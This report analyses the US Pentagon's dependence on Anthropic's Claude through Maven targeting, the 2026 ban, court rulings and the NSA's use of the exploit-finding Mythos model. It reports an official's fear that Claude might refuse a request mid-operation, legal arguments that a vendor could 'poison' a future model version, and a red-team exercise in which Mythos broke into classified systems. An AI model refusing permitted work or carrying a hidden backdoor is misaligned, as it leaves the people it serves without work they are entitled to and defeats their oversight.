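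Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) described Claude as the only model available in the military's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available in unclassified ones. However, Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that Microsoft's cloud services with OpenAI models were already approved for the highest classification level. Google also had isolated systems approved for secret and top secret work, according to TechRepublic.

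The Pentagon seems to have lacked a second model that worked inside the systems its staff used. Even an approved alternative can be months away from use. Michael said that connecting a model to classified systems took a lot of work, so he could not simply turn on a few others.

### Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that they had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the military used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.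 Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

Michael told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military had used its software in the raid, and that the question alarmed him. Anthropic says it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Michael worried that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next such operation. He said that when he raised this with Hegseth, the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" and realised they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

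Michael's statement is strong evidence that senior officials believed they were dependent, although he was defending the break with Anthropic when he made it. Part of his fear seems misplaced, because Anthropic cannot shut down a copy of Claude that it has handed over. A refusal by Claude was more plausible, because the copy keeps the training that makes the model refuse.

The war on Iran began on 28 February, hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The military kept using it under the six-month phase-out. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed.

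Most of the detailed claims about Claude's part in this come from unnamed sources. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted the core of a Washington Post report, in which three people familiar with Maven said it helped find and prioritise targets in real time. Two of them said most parts of the military used Claude and Maven together every day. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* relays the Post's strongest claim, from two unnamed sources, that the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them.

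According to The Decoder, the Post also reported that commanders had come to depend on the system so heavily that the government would use its powers to keep it until a replacement was ready if Amodei told the military to stop using it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a separate Wall Street Journal report that listed Central Command's uses of Claude as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". None of these accounts explains how much of the work Claude did and how much the rest of Maven did.

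Officials who spoke publicly were less specific. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, on "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift through data in seconds. It also quotes Cameron Stanley, who runs CDAO, on how Maven replaced the eight or nine systems that commanders once had to consult. Neither mentions Claude in those remarks.

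The 1,000-target figure is a poor measure of what AI contributed that day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the opening day had roughly three times the average. Planners had probably prepared many of the first targets long before, since Albergotti's sources described a list for Iran that the military had compiled over decades.

That list contained at least one mistake. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. An early report linked the strike to a "Claude-based system". The military's preliminary investigation pointed instead to old intelligence that still showed the school as part of a neighbouring base, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for missing the change. Even if no language model chose the school, a faster process gives people less time to catch such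 an error.

### Was Claude's part overstated?

Vincent Carchidi, a defence analyst, thinks much of the coverage overstated Claude's role. In Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, he calls it a significant but not strictly necessary addition to Maven. The software that combines data and assesses bomb damage is older than any large language model. He draws on the journalist Shashank Joshi to describe Claude as a kind of interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets directly. Without it, operators would do more steps by hand. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* is a shorter version of the same analysis.

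Carchidi's point about the older software is convincing, and the 18th Airborne's results support it. His description of Claude's role is less certain, and he admits that his picture of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible responses, which is considerably more than an interface does. Klare goes further and credits Claude and Maven together with generating and ranking target lists, but Maven also has other software for making recommendations, so it is unclear how much of this Claude does.

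Maven later proved able to run without Claude. Michael told Vincent in September that the Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better and found Grok much faster. Michael had forced the change, so he had a strong reason to praise the replacements, but Maven did keep running. No public account describes how well it runs with no language model at all, which a government would need to know if it had to shut down several providers at once.

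### How dependent was each kind of user?

The four signs of dependence give very different results for an office worker on GenAI.mil and a targeting cell that used Maven with Claude at the start of 2026:

| Sign | Office work on GenAI.mil | Targeting with Maven and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task | Small for most users, who write fewer than two prompts a week on average | Large for Maven as a whole; disputed for Claude |
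| Time to replace the model | Minutes since August 2026, plus the time to move any saved projects | Months |
| Could staff work without it? | Yes, and nearly all of them did until December 2025 | Without Claude, probably, but more slowly; without Maven, only with far more people |
| Approved alternative | Two other models since August 2026, none on the platform before | None in working use |

GenAI.mil offered only Gemini for almost nine months. The lack of an alternative had little effect on staff who could still do the work themselves, but it mattered a great deal in the targeting cell, because people there were planning operations around the software's speed.

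The table's second column also covers two different suppliers. Losing Claude would have slowed the cell, perhaps badly, until another model replaced it. It would have been much worse to lose Palantir's platform, because it holds the map, the data connections and the tools for ordering strikes. The Pentagon has since committed itself further to that platform. On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 financial year, nearly three times the combined ceiling of the four AI agreements.

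## What happened when the Pentagon ordered Claude removed?

Emil Michael said the Pentagon's break with Anthropic began when the company asked Palantir about the Maduro raid. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said the question had implied disapproval, because people were shot during the operation. Anthropic flatly denied this. Michael later raised what appears to be the same exchange in court, but the Northern District of California noted that he named nothing Anthropic had done to stop the military from using Claude. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

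After the "whoa moment" about depending on one supplier, the Pentagon began looking for others. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael contacted OpenAI, while the Pentagon brought in xAI for classified work and tried to clear Google's models too. Michael said he wanted all of them on the same terms because he needed redundancy. He conceded that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", while its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers.

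### "All lawful purposes" against two limits

The argument over contract terms began before the raid. In autumn 2025, when the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which fire with no human involvement. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

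Michael said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, so the department didn't need a supplier to forbid them. Officials also complained that the boundaries of the two categories were unclear, and that they would end up negotiating individual uses with a software company. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception, though a commander under attack can't wait for such a call. Jerry McGinn, who studies the defence industry at CSIS, said in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) that contractors don't usually get to tell the Pentagon how to use their products, but added that AI is new and largely untested.

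Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable to direct weapons without a human. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not rule out such monitoring. Part of the protection against autonomous weapons was the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in either way, and Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the limits had never affected a mission. The two sides were arguing about who would decide whether to allow those uses if the Pentagon's intentions changed.

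### Two opposite threats

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from everyone who worked with the department. Alternatively, it might get Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government make companies supply what it considers essential to national defence.

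The judge in California thought these threats undermined each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. That reasoning counts against the official charge that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. But a customer can sincerely fear a supplier because the supplier is essential, which is roughly what Michael said he had felt after the Maduro raid.

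Amodei refused on 26 February, and Trump and Hegseth announced the ban the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was the first time the government had used that designation against an American company, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March.

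If The Washington Post's source was right, the government also seems to have been ready to use its powers to stop Anthropic from withdrawing Claude before there was a replacement. The most likely such power was the Defense Production Act. This was never tested, because Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026), he called it a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat. The Pentagon already held its copies of Claude, so if Anthropic had withdrawn, it would mainly have lost new versions and technical help.

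### How the removal was supposed to work

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued detailed instructions in a memo dated 6 March. She gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and told officials to start with those supporting critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by the deadline that they had stopped using Claude on Pentagon work.

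Davies also allowed exemptions, which she alone could grant, but only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and for which "no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Officials were to remove Claude from the most important systems first, but those systems were also the most likely to qualify for an exemption.

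The deadline then moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from internal memos:

| Date of order | Who gave it | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | Six months | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies | 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies | 180 days | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory, for its own contractors | 54 days | 1 September |

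Davies's second memo restarted the 180-day count 27 days after the first, so the deadline fell 27 days later. The two memos were almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

The Pentagon did not explain the change. A week earlier, the Northern District of California had temporarily blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. Davies probably reissued the order so that it no longer relied on the blocked designation. If so, those 27 days resulted from the lawsuit and are weak evidence of how hard Claude was to replace.

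Paperwork also took up some of the time. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, after 49 of the 180 days had passed. Seven weeks later, its research laboratory wrote to contractors and asked them to report, by 1 August, any use of Claude.

Many contractors could not easily tell where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may run an application without knowing that it uses Claude. Turner pointed out that contractors might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Trade associations told the California court about cancelled contracts and disrupted work. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected "minimal impacts", because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

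Contractors could still use Claude for some Pentagon work. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports a concession by government lawyers in the California case. They said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid this separately. Code written by Claude could therefore run in a system that did not include Claude itself.

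### When did Claude leave the war effort?

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the military was still using Claude in the Iran war on 17 March. That day, Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing it there.

Michael gave Vincent and other reporters his 90% figure on 10 September and said the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, so the remaining 10% could have been a few forgotten accounts or the hardest part of the job.

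A Pentagon official told the BBC on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish summary of the BBC's report, cites former defence officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, who said the military had used Claude until late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran. They considered it essential for processing large amounts of information. Genbeta also reports that Claude was still in Maven only days before the Pentagon's statement, more than a month after Hegseth's August deadline.

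That is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim in September that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". Michael had reason to make the change look easy, while the BBC's sources included people who had left the department and whose knowledge may have been out of date. Both accounts could be partly true if headquarters thought the move was finished before the people using the system did. That could have happened if Palantir changed Maven's main model in the spring or summer while some units kept assistants they had built around Claude, or if Davies had exempted a unit.

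Nobody has officially explained why the removal ran past Hegseth's deadline. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), published by the Korean news site iNews24, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. This is plausible, but the restarted deadline alone explains most of the delay.

### How quickly did civilian agencies switch?

Agencies outside the six-month phase-out had to stop immediately, and many did. On 27 February, the day of the order, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced it was dropping all Anthropic products. State Department officials received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. In early March, the Department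 of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools.

The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, then told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Officials apparently expected the loss to be a nuisance rather than a threat to patients' lives, since they would otherwise have made those checks first.

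The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, went further and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. The other agencies mostly closed accounts and left staff to keep working without them.

Agencies that had quickly stopped using Claude were free to use it again from 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order, when the California court's preliminary injunction restored the earlier position. The court later found that five agencies, including Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. Four weeks is long enough to show that an office can manage without a chatbot, but too short to show whether its staff would still notice the loss after a year.

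At most, then, a typical civilian agency took about a week, while the Pentagon took 220 days from Trump's order to the October statement. The comparison exaggerates the difference in dependence, because the agencies were following different orders and people tend to use the time they're given. But someone decided that the Pentagon needed six months, most likely because officials thought it could not stop at once the way the Treasury could.

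### What did the courts say about Anthropic's control over Claude?

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. The California case concerned a 2010 law against sabotage of national security systems. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

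Michael had justified the California designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it could not access a model it had already delivered, he dropped the claim and wrote only about the danger of updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude.

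The court rejected this as well, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Government lawyers offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate, and did not claim that an audit of the existing software had found any tampering. The judge added that many suppliers of defence software could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

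The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the beginning. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the second designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but gave more weight to the harm of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. The judges also noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, with built-in safeguards against uses the company considered harmful. They ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

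At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, they formed the majority that upheld the designation, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

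The two courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest, since the dispute had narrowed to Anthropic's control over future versions. The California judge thought the Pentagon could protect itself by testing the next version or declining to install it. That works for a while, but a customer that has to keep up with the field can't keep declining new versions. The D.C. Circuit's concern about updates better reflects how a military depends on an AI company over several years. But that concern would apply equally to OpenAI, Google or xAI, so it is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic.

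### Did dependence delay the exit, or cause it?

There is good evidence that the Pentagon still needed Claude for some time after deciding to stop using it. Before the ban, one official predicted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Another official told Axios that the replacement would have to be orderly, and that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work. Stanley's estimate in March also supports this conclusion, as does the decision to use the banned model in a war, since a department with a working substitute would have had strong reason to use that instead.

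The missed deadline is much weaker evidence of dependence than the six months that the government allowed at the start. The Pentagon announced the end of its use of Claude 39 days after Hegseth's original date. The two memos account for 33 of those days, because each started a new count. The other six fall between the 29 September deadline and the official's statement, and Claude may already have been gone for some of them. Officials may have welcomed the extra weeks, but the dates can be explained without assuming that.

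Michael's account of the "whoa moment" supports the idea that dependence also caused the exit. Hegseth expressed a similar fear in his announcement when he accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

Fear of dependence explains the search for more suppliers better than it explains the ban. Michael said he wanted redundancy, which would mean keeping the department's best model and adding others, but removing Claude left it with one fewer supplier. The demand for "all lawful uses" also came before the raid. After the designation, Michael was still trying to sign a contract that would have kept Claude, so he would evidently accept the dependence if he got the terms he wanted.

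The choice of replacement also fits poorly with the explanation that the Pentagon was mainly worried about a supplier's control over its AI. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work, which leaves it with more control than Anthropic had. More likely, dependence made Anthropic's two limits seem intolerable to officials who might otherwise have ignored them. Anger at Anthropic's public criticism, which the California court considered decisive, then turned a contract dispute into a ban.

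The Pentagon could act on that anger partly because it had alternatives. xAI had won approval for classified work in the same week as the ban, and OpenAI was ready to sign. Their models were months away from replacing Claude in Maven, but commanders could expect the gap to close. The case doesn't show how long the Pentagon would have kept Claude if no rival had been close, or if every company's models had shared the same fault.

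The Pentagon also wanted control over how the military used Claude, though officials cited danger in the paperwork. In her March memo, Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" and gave units 180 days to act. If Pentagon officials believed that warning, they knowingly fought a war with a potentially catastrophic product because they could not yet replace it. They probably didn't believe it, given Michael's email about a nearly finished deal and the government's continued interest in Anthropic's newer Mythos model. A government that did fear a model would have more reason to hurry. But if officials reused Davies's exemption in a real emergency, the units that relied most on the dangerous model would have the best case for keeping it.

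## Why did agencies still use a model from the banned company?

In April 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, soon had access to it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was using a new model from a company that its own department had declared a security risk.

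### What could Mythos do?

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider take control of the machine. Finding such a flaw and writing code to exploit it normally take specialist skill. Anthropic said Mythos could do both in every major operating system and web browser, including with "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about. It also said the model could let non-experts create sophisticated attacks, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Defenders need the same skill, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

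Anthropic considered a public release of Mythos too dangerous. It gave the model to around 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named, so that they could repair their own systems first. This programme, Project Glasswing, later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An agency that wanted Mythos therefore had to negotiate with Anthropic rather than order it from a GSA price list.

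The NSA could use Mythos for both defence and attack. Its red teams, which break into the government's own networks with permission, could use it to look for weak points, and other staff could look for ways into foreign networks. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

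### From talks to a contract

Agencies began asking the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, and the office replied by email that it was looking into it. By mid-April the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One administration official told Axios: "All the intel agencies use Anthropic. Every agency except War wants to." The official gave the example of the Energy Department, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and doesn't much care about Anthropic's limits on weapons. A second official accused the company of using "fear tactics" to find friends in government, but admitted they were working.

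On 17 April, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Both sides called the meeting productive.

Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources who said the NSA was already using Mythos. One of them said its use was also spreading elsewhere in the Defense Department. If so, the first official's remark was too simple, because part of the department wanted Anthropic's tools as well. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* that it could not immediately verify the story.

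Evidence from June leaves little doubt that the NSA used the model. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said publicly that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood an authorised red-team exercise, Defense One reported. The correction makes the story much less alarming, but the official took for granted that the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos.

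Most of what is known about the terms still comes from unnamed sources. In May the New York Times reported that Wiles had personally approved an arrangement to supply the NSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* summarises the contract, which the two sides were then finalising. The contract bars the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly leaves out the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused in February. The White House wanted to use it as a template for agreements with other companies.

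About six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA by early June, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Small Wars Journal (2026). TechRepublic reported that they were teaching officials to use Mythos and helping them build custom applications. Such applications would make the model harder to replace, as they did in Maven.

NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of 5 June, lets agency heads grant a temporary exception for a supplier they would otherwise have to drop. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* linked the exception to the NSA's use of Mythos. The link is plausible, but the memorandum names no company, and reporters did not cite a signed waiver for the NSA. Wiles had reportedly approved the NSA's use weeks earlier, so any waiver probably formalized an arrangement that already existed.

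In August, officials told the New York Times that the NSA could use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, including to test the military's defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. No public account confirms that the NSA has used Mythos in a live attack.

### The government briefly cuts off the NSA

The administration interrupted the NSA's access in June, probably by accident. It imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, even some of the engineers who had built them. Anthropic responded by pulling back the release of Mythos 5, the successor to the preview version, and of another new model, Fable 5. One unnamed person told Defense One that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos. Another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.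 The official who had corrected Warner said the red teams had also lost access, because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing.

The interruption was short. By 27 June, Moon (2026) had reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that selected organisations were getting Mythos back. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department's permission would restore both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration gave no public reason for the reversal.

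So for a week or two, the government did take a model away from intelligence staff who valued it. This is only weak evidence that officials would do so knowingly, because the controls were aimed at foreigners and nobody seems to have planned for the effect on the NSA. It is also unclear whether the NSA's complaints contributed to the reversal, since companies and allied governments had lost access too and had their own reasons to object.

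### Did the ban give way because Mythos had no substitute?

The Pentagon kept to its ban where other models could do the work. By August, officials said close to 100% of the military systems that had run the classified version of Claude had switched to other companies' models. One official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The department had once spent months clearing ChatGPT. The Pentagon still did not allow Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code.

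In April, no other available model seemed able to do the same work as Mythos. When the Pentagon realised it had barred itself from using the model, "panic set in", according to a former official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A recently departed senior official said that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

The worry behind these dramatic, anonymous remarks was sensible. US experts estimated that China was perhaps six months or less behind in developing the most advanced models. Hegseth had given the military six months to replace Claude. If the NSA had spent those six months waiting for an American rival to match Mythos, the United States might have lost its entire lead before its own spies could use it.

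Hardware also limited the NSA's choice of models. The newest models from OpenAI and other companies needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which intelligence agencies were short of, while Mythos could run on older chips. According to the report that The Decoder summarises, this made Mythos the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks.

This part of the dependence should be temporary. The White House approved $9 billion for new AI chips, though Congress still had to agree. Once the NSA can run several companies' models, officials will have a much weaker case for an exception to the ban. If the agency still keeps Mythos, either the model will still be better at the work or the NSA will have built too much around it to switch.

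The lack of a substitute may also have improved Anthropic's bargaining position. In February the Pentagon banned the company rather than accept a limit on domestic surveillance. Three months later, if the reports are right, the White House accepted a related limit to get Mythos. The limit was probably easier to accept this time because the NSA mainly collects foreign intelligence, and the White House may have been more flexible than Hegseth.

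Not every agency that needed Mythos had it, however. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect banks, power plants and other civilian targets, so it had an obvious use for the model. Another Axios *Scoop* (21 April 2026) cited two sources who said that CISA had no access, although the NSA did and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under Trump, but Axios could not tell whether this had slowed CISA's request for access.

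The Air Force's treatment of its contractors is a less clear case. Within a month of its July letter about removing Anthropic's products, it wrote to them again, telling them to "stand by". The New York Times took this as a sign that Hegseth was struggling to punish Anthropic without harming the military. The Air Force may instead have been waiting for the courts, since it warned in the second letter that the guidance could change again depending on the outcome of the lawsuits. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic was absolute.

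### Or did agencies simply have separate policies?

Perhaps the agencies didn't need an exception, because the government no longer had a single ban. This explanation fits the civilian agencies well. After the California court's injunction in March, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government, so the Treasury broke no rule by negotiating for Mythos. Civilian agencies also used ordinary Claude, which had plenty of substitutes, so their return to Anthropic doesn't show that they needed it.

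The situation was less orderly than "separate policies" suggests. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, found in June that agencies were pressing for the model while the White House had still not told them how they could use it.

In September, senior officials were still describing Anthropic's standing differently. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later, Emil Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk for the Defense Department and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The statements could both be accurate, because each man was describing his own department's position.

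This explanation is harder to apply to the NSA, because the agency answers to the defence secretary who imposed the ban. In May, a Times reporter asked Michael whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favour. "Not at the Department of War," he said. The same month, the paper reported that Wiles had approved the NSA arrangement. The White House had apparently overruled the Pentagon's policy for one of the Pentagon's own agencies.

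Political division made this possible, but it doesn't explain why the White House intervened for Mythos and left the ban on ordinary Claude in place. Both models came from the same company, and the Defense Department had the same leaders throughout. The main difference was that commanders could replace Claude with ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, while the NSA had no substitute for Mythos. This is the best reason to think that the lack of a substitute mattered, but it is only one case, and the NSA had advantages that most agencies lack, including a secret mission and a sympathetic White House.

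### Did the NSA stop using Mythos in October?

A Pentagon official told the BBC on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Taken literally, that would have included the NSA. But *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), BBC News Mundo's Spanish-language version of the story in the newspaper Prensa Libre, focused mainly on Claude's role in analysing intelligence through Maven and the move to other models there.

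There is good reason to read the statement narrowly. In August, Pentagon officials were already describing the removal as nearly complete while other officials said the NSA was using Mythos. The Pentagon's figure covered systems that had run the classified version of Claude, so an experiment with a newer model would not have counted. If officials used the same definition in October, they could have reported that all use had ended while the NSA was still using Mythos. The NSA might also have stopped by then, but nobody has said so publicly.

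In December 2026 the government's position was still split. The federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the Pentagon's ban in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but civilian agencies could buy Claude at a discount through GSA. In October Anthropic had confirmed that a federal security team used Mythos to find a serious flaw, but it did not name the agency. It was not publicly known whether the NSA still had Mythos.

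## Does buying from several providers make a shutdown easier?

Emil Michael responded to the Pentagon's reliance on one supplier by signing up more. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Michael said that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

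A government that buys from several providers can shut one down and move its work to the others. This helps much less if the shutdown order covers all of them.

### What the companies agreed to

Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported four days before the ban that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the ban, and Google followed in late April. The War Department listed all three in its May announcement, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs.

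| Company | Date in 2026 | Permitted use | Limits the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Reported 23 February | All lawful use | None reported |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amended by 2 March | All lawful purposes | Three red lines; cloud only; OpenAI runs the safety software; no use by the Pentagon's intelligence agencies without a new agreement |
| Google | Late April | All lawful use | Wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, without a veto |
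| Nvidia, Microsoft, AWS, Reflection, Oracle | 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | None announced |

OpenAI's red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its published weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that later policy changes would not weaken its limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. Keeping the model in the cloud is probably the stronger protection, since OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself.

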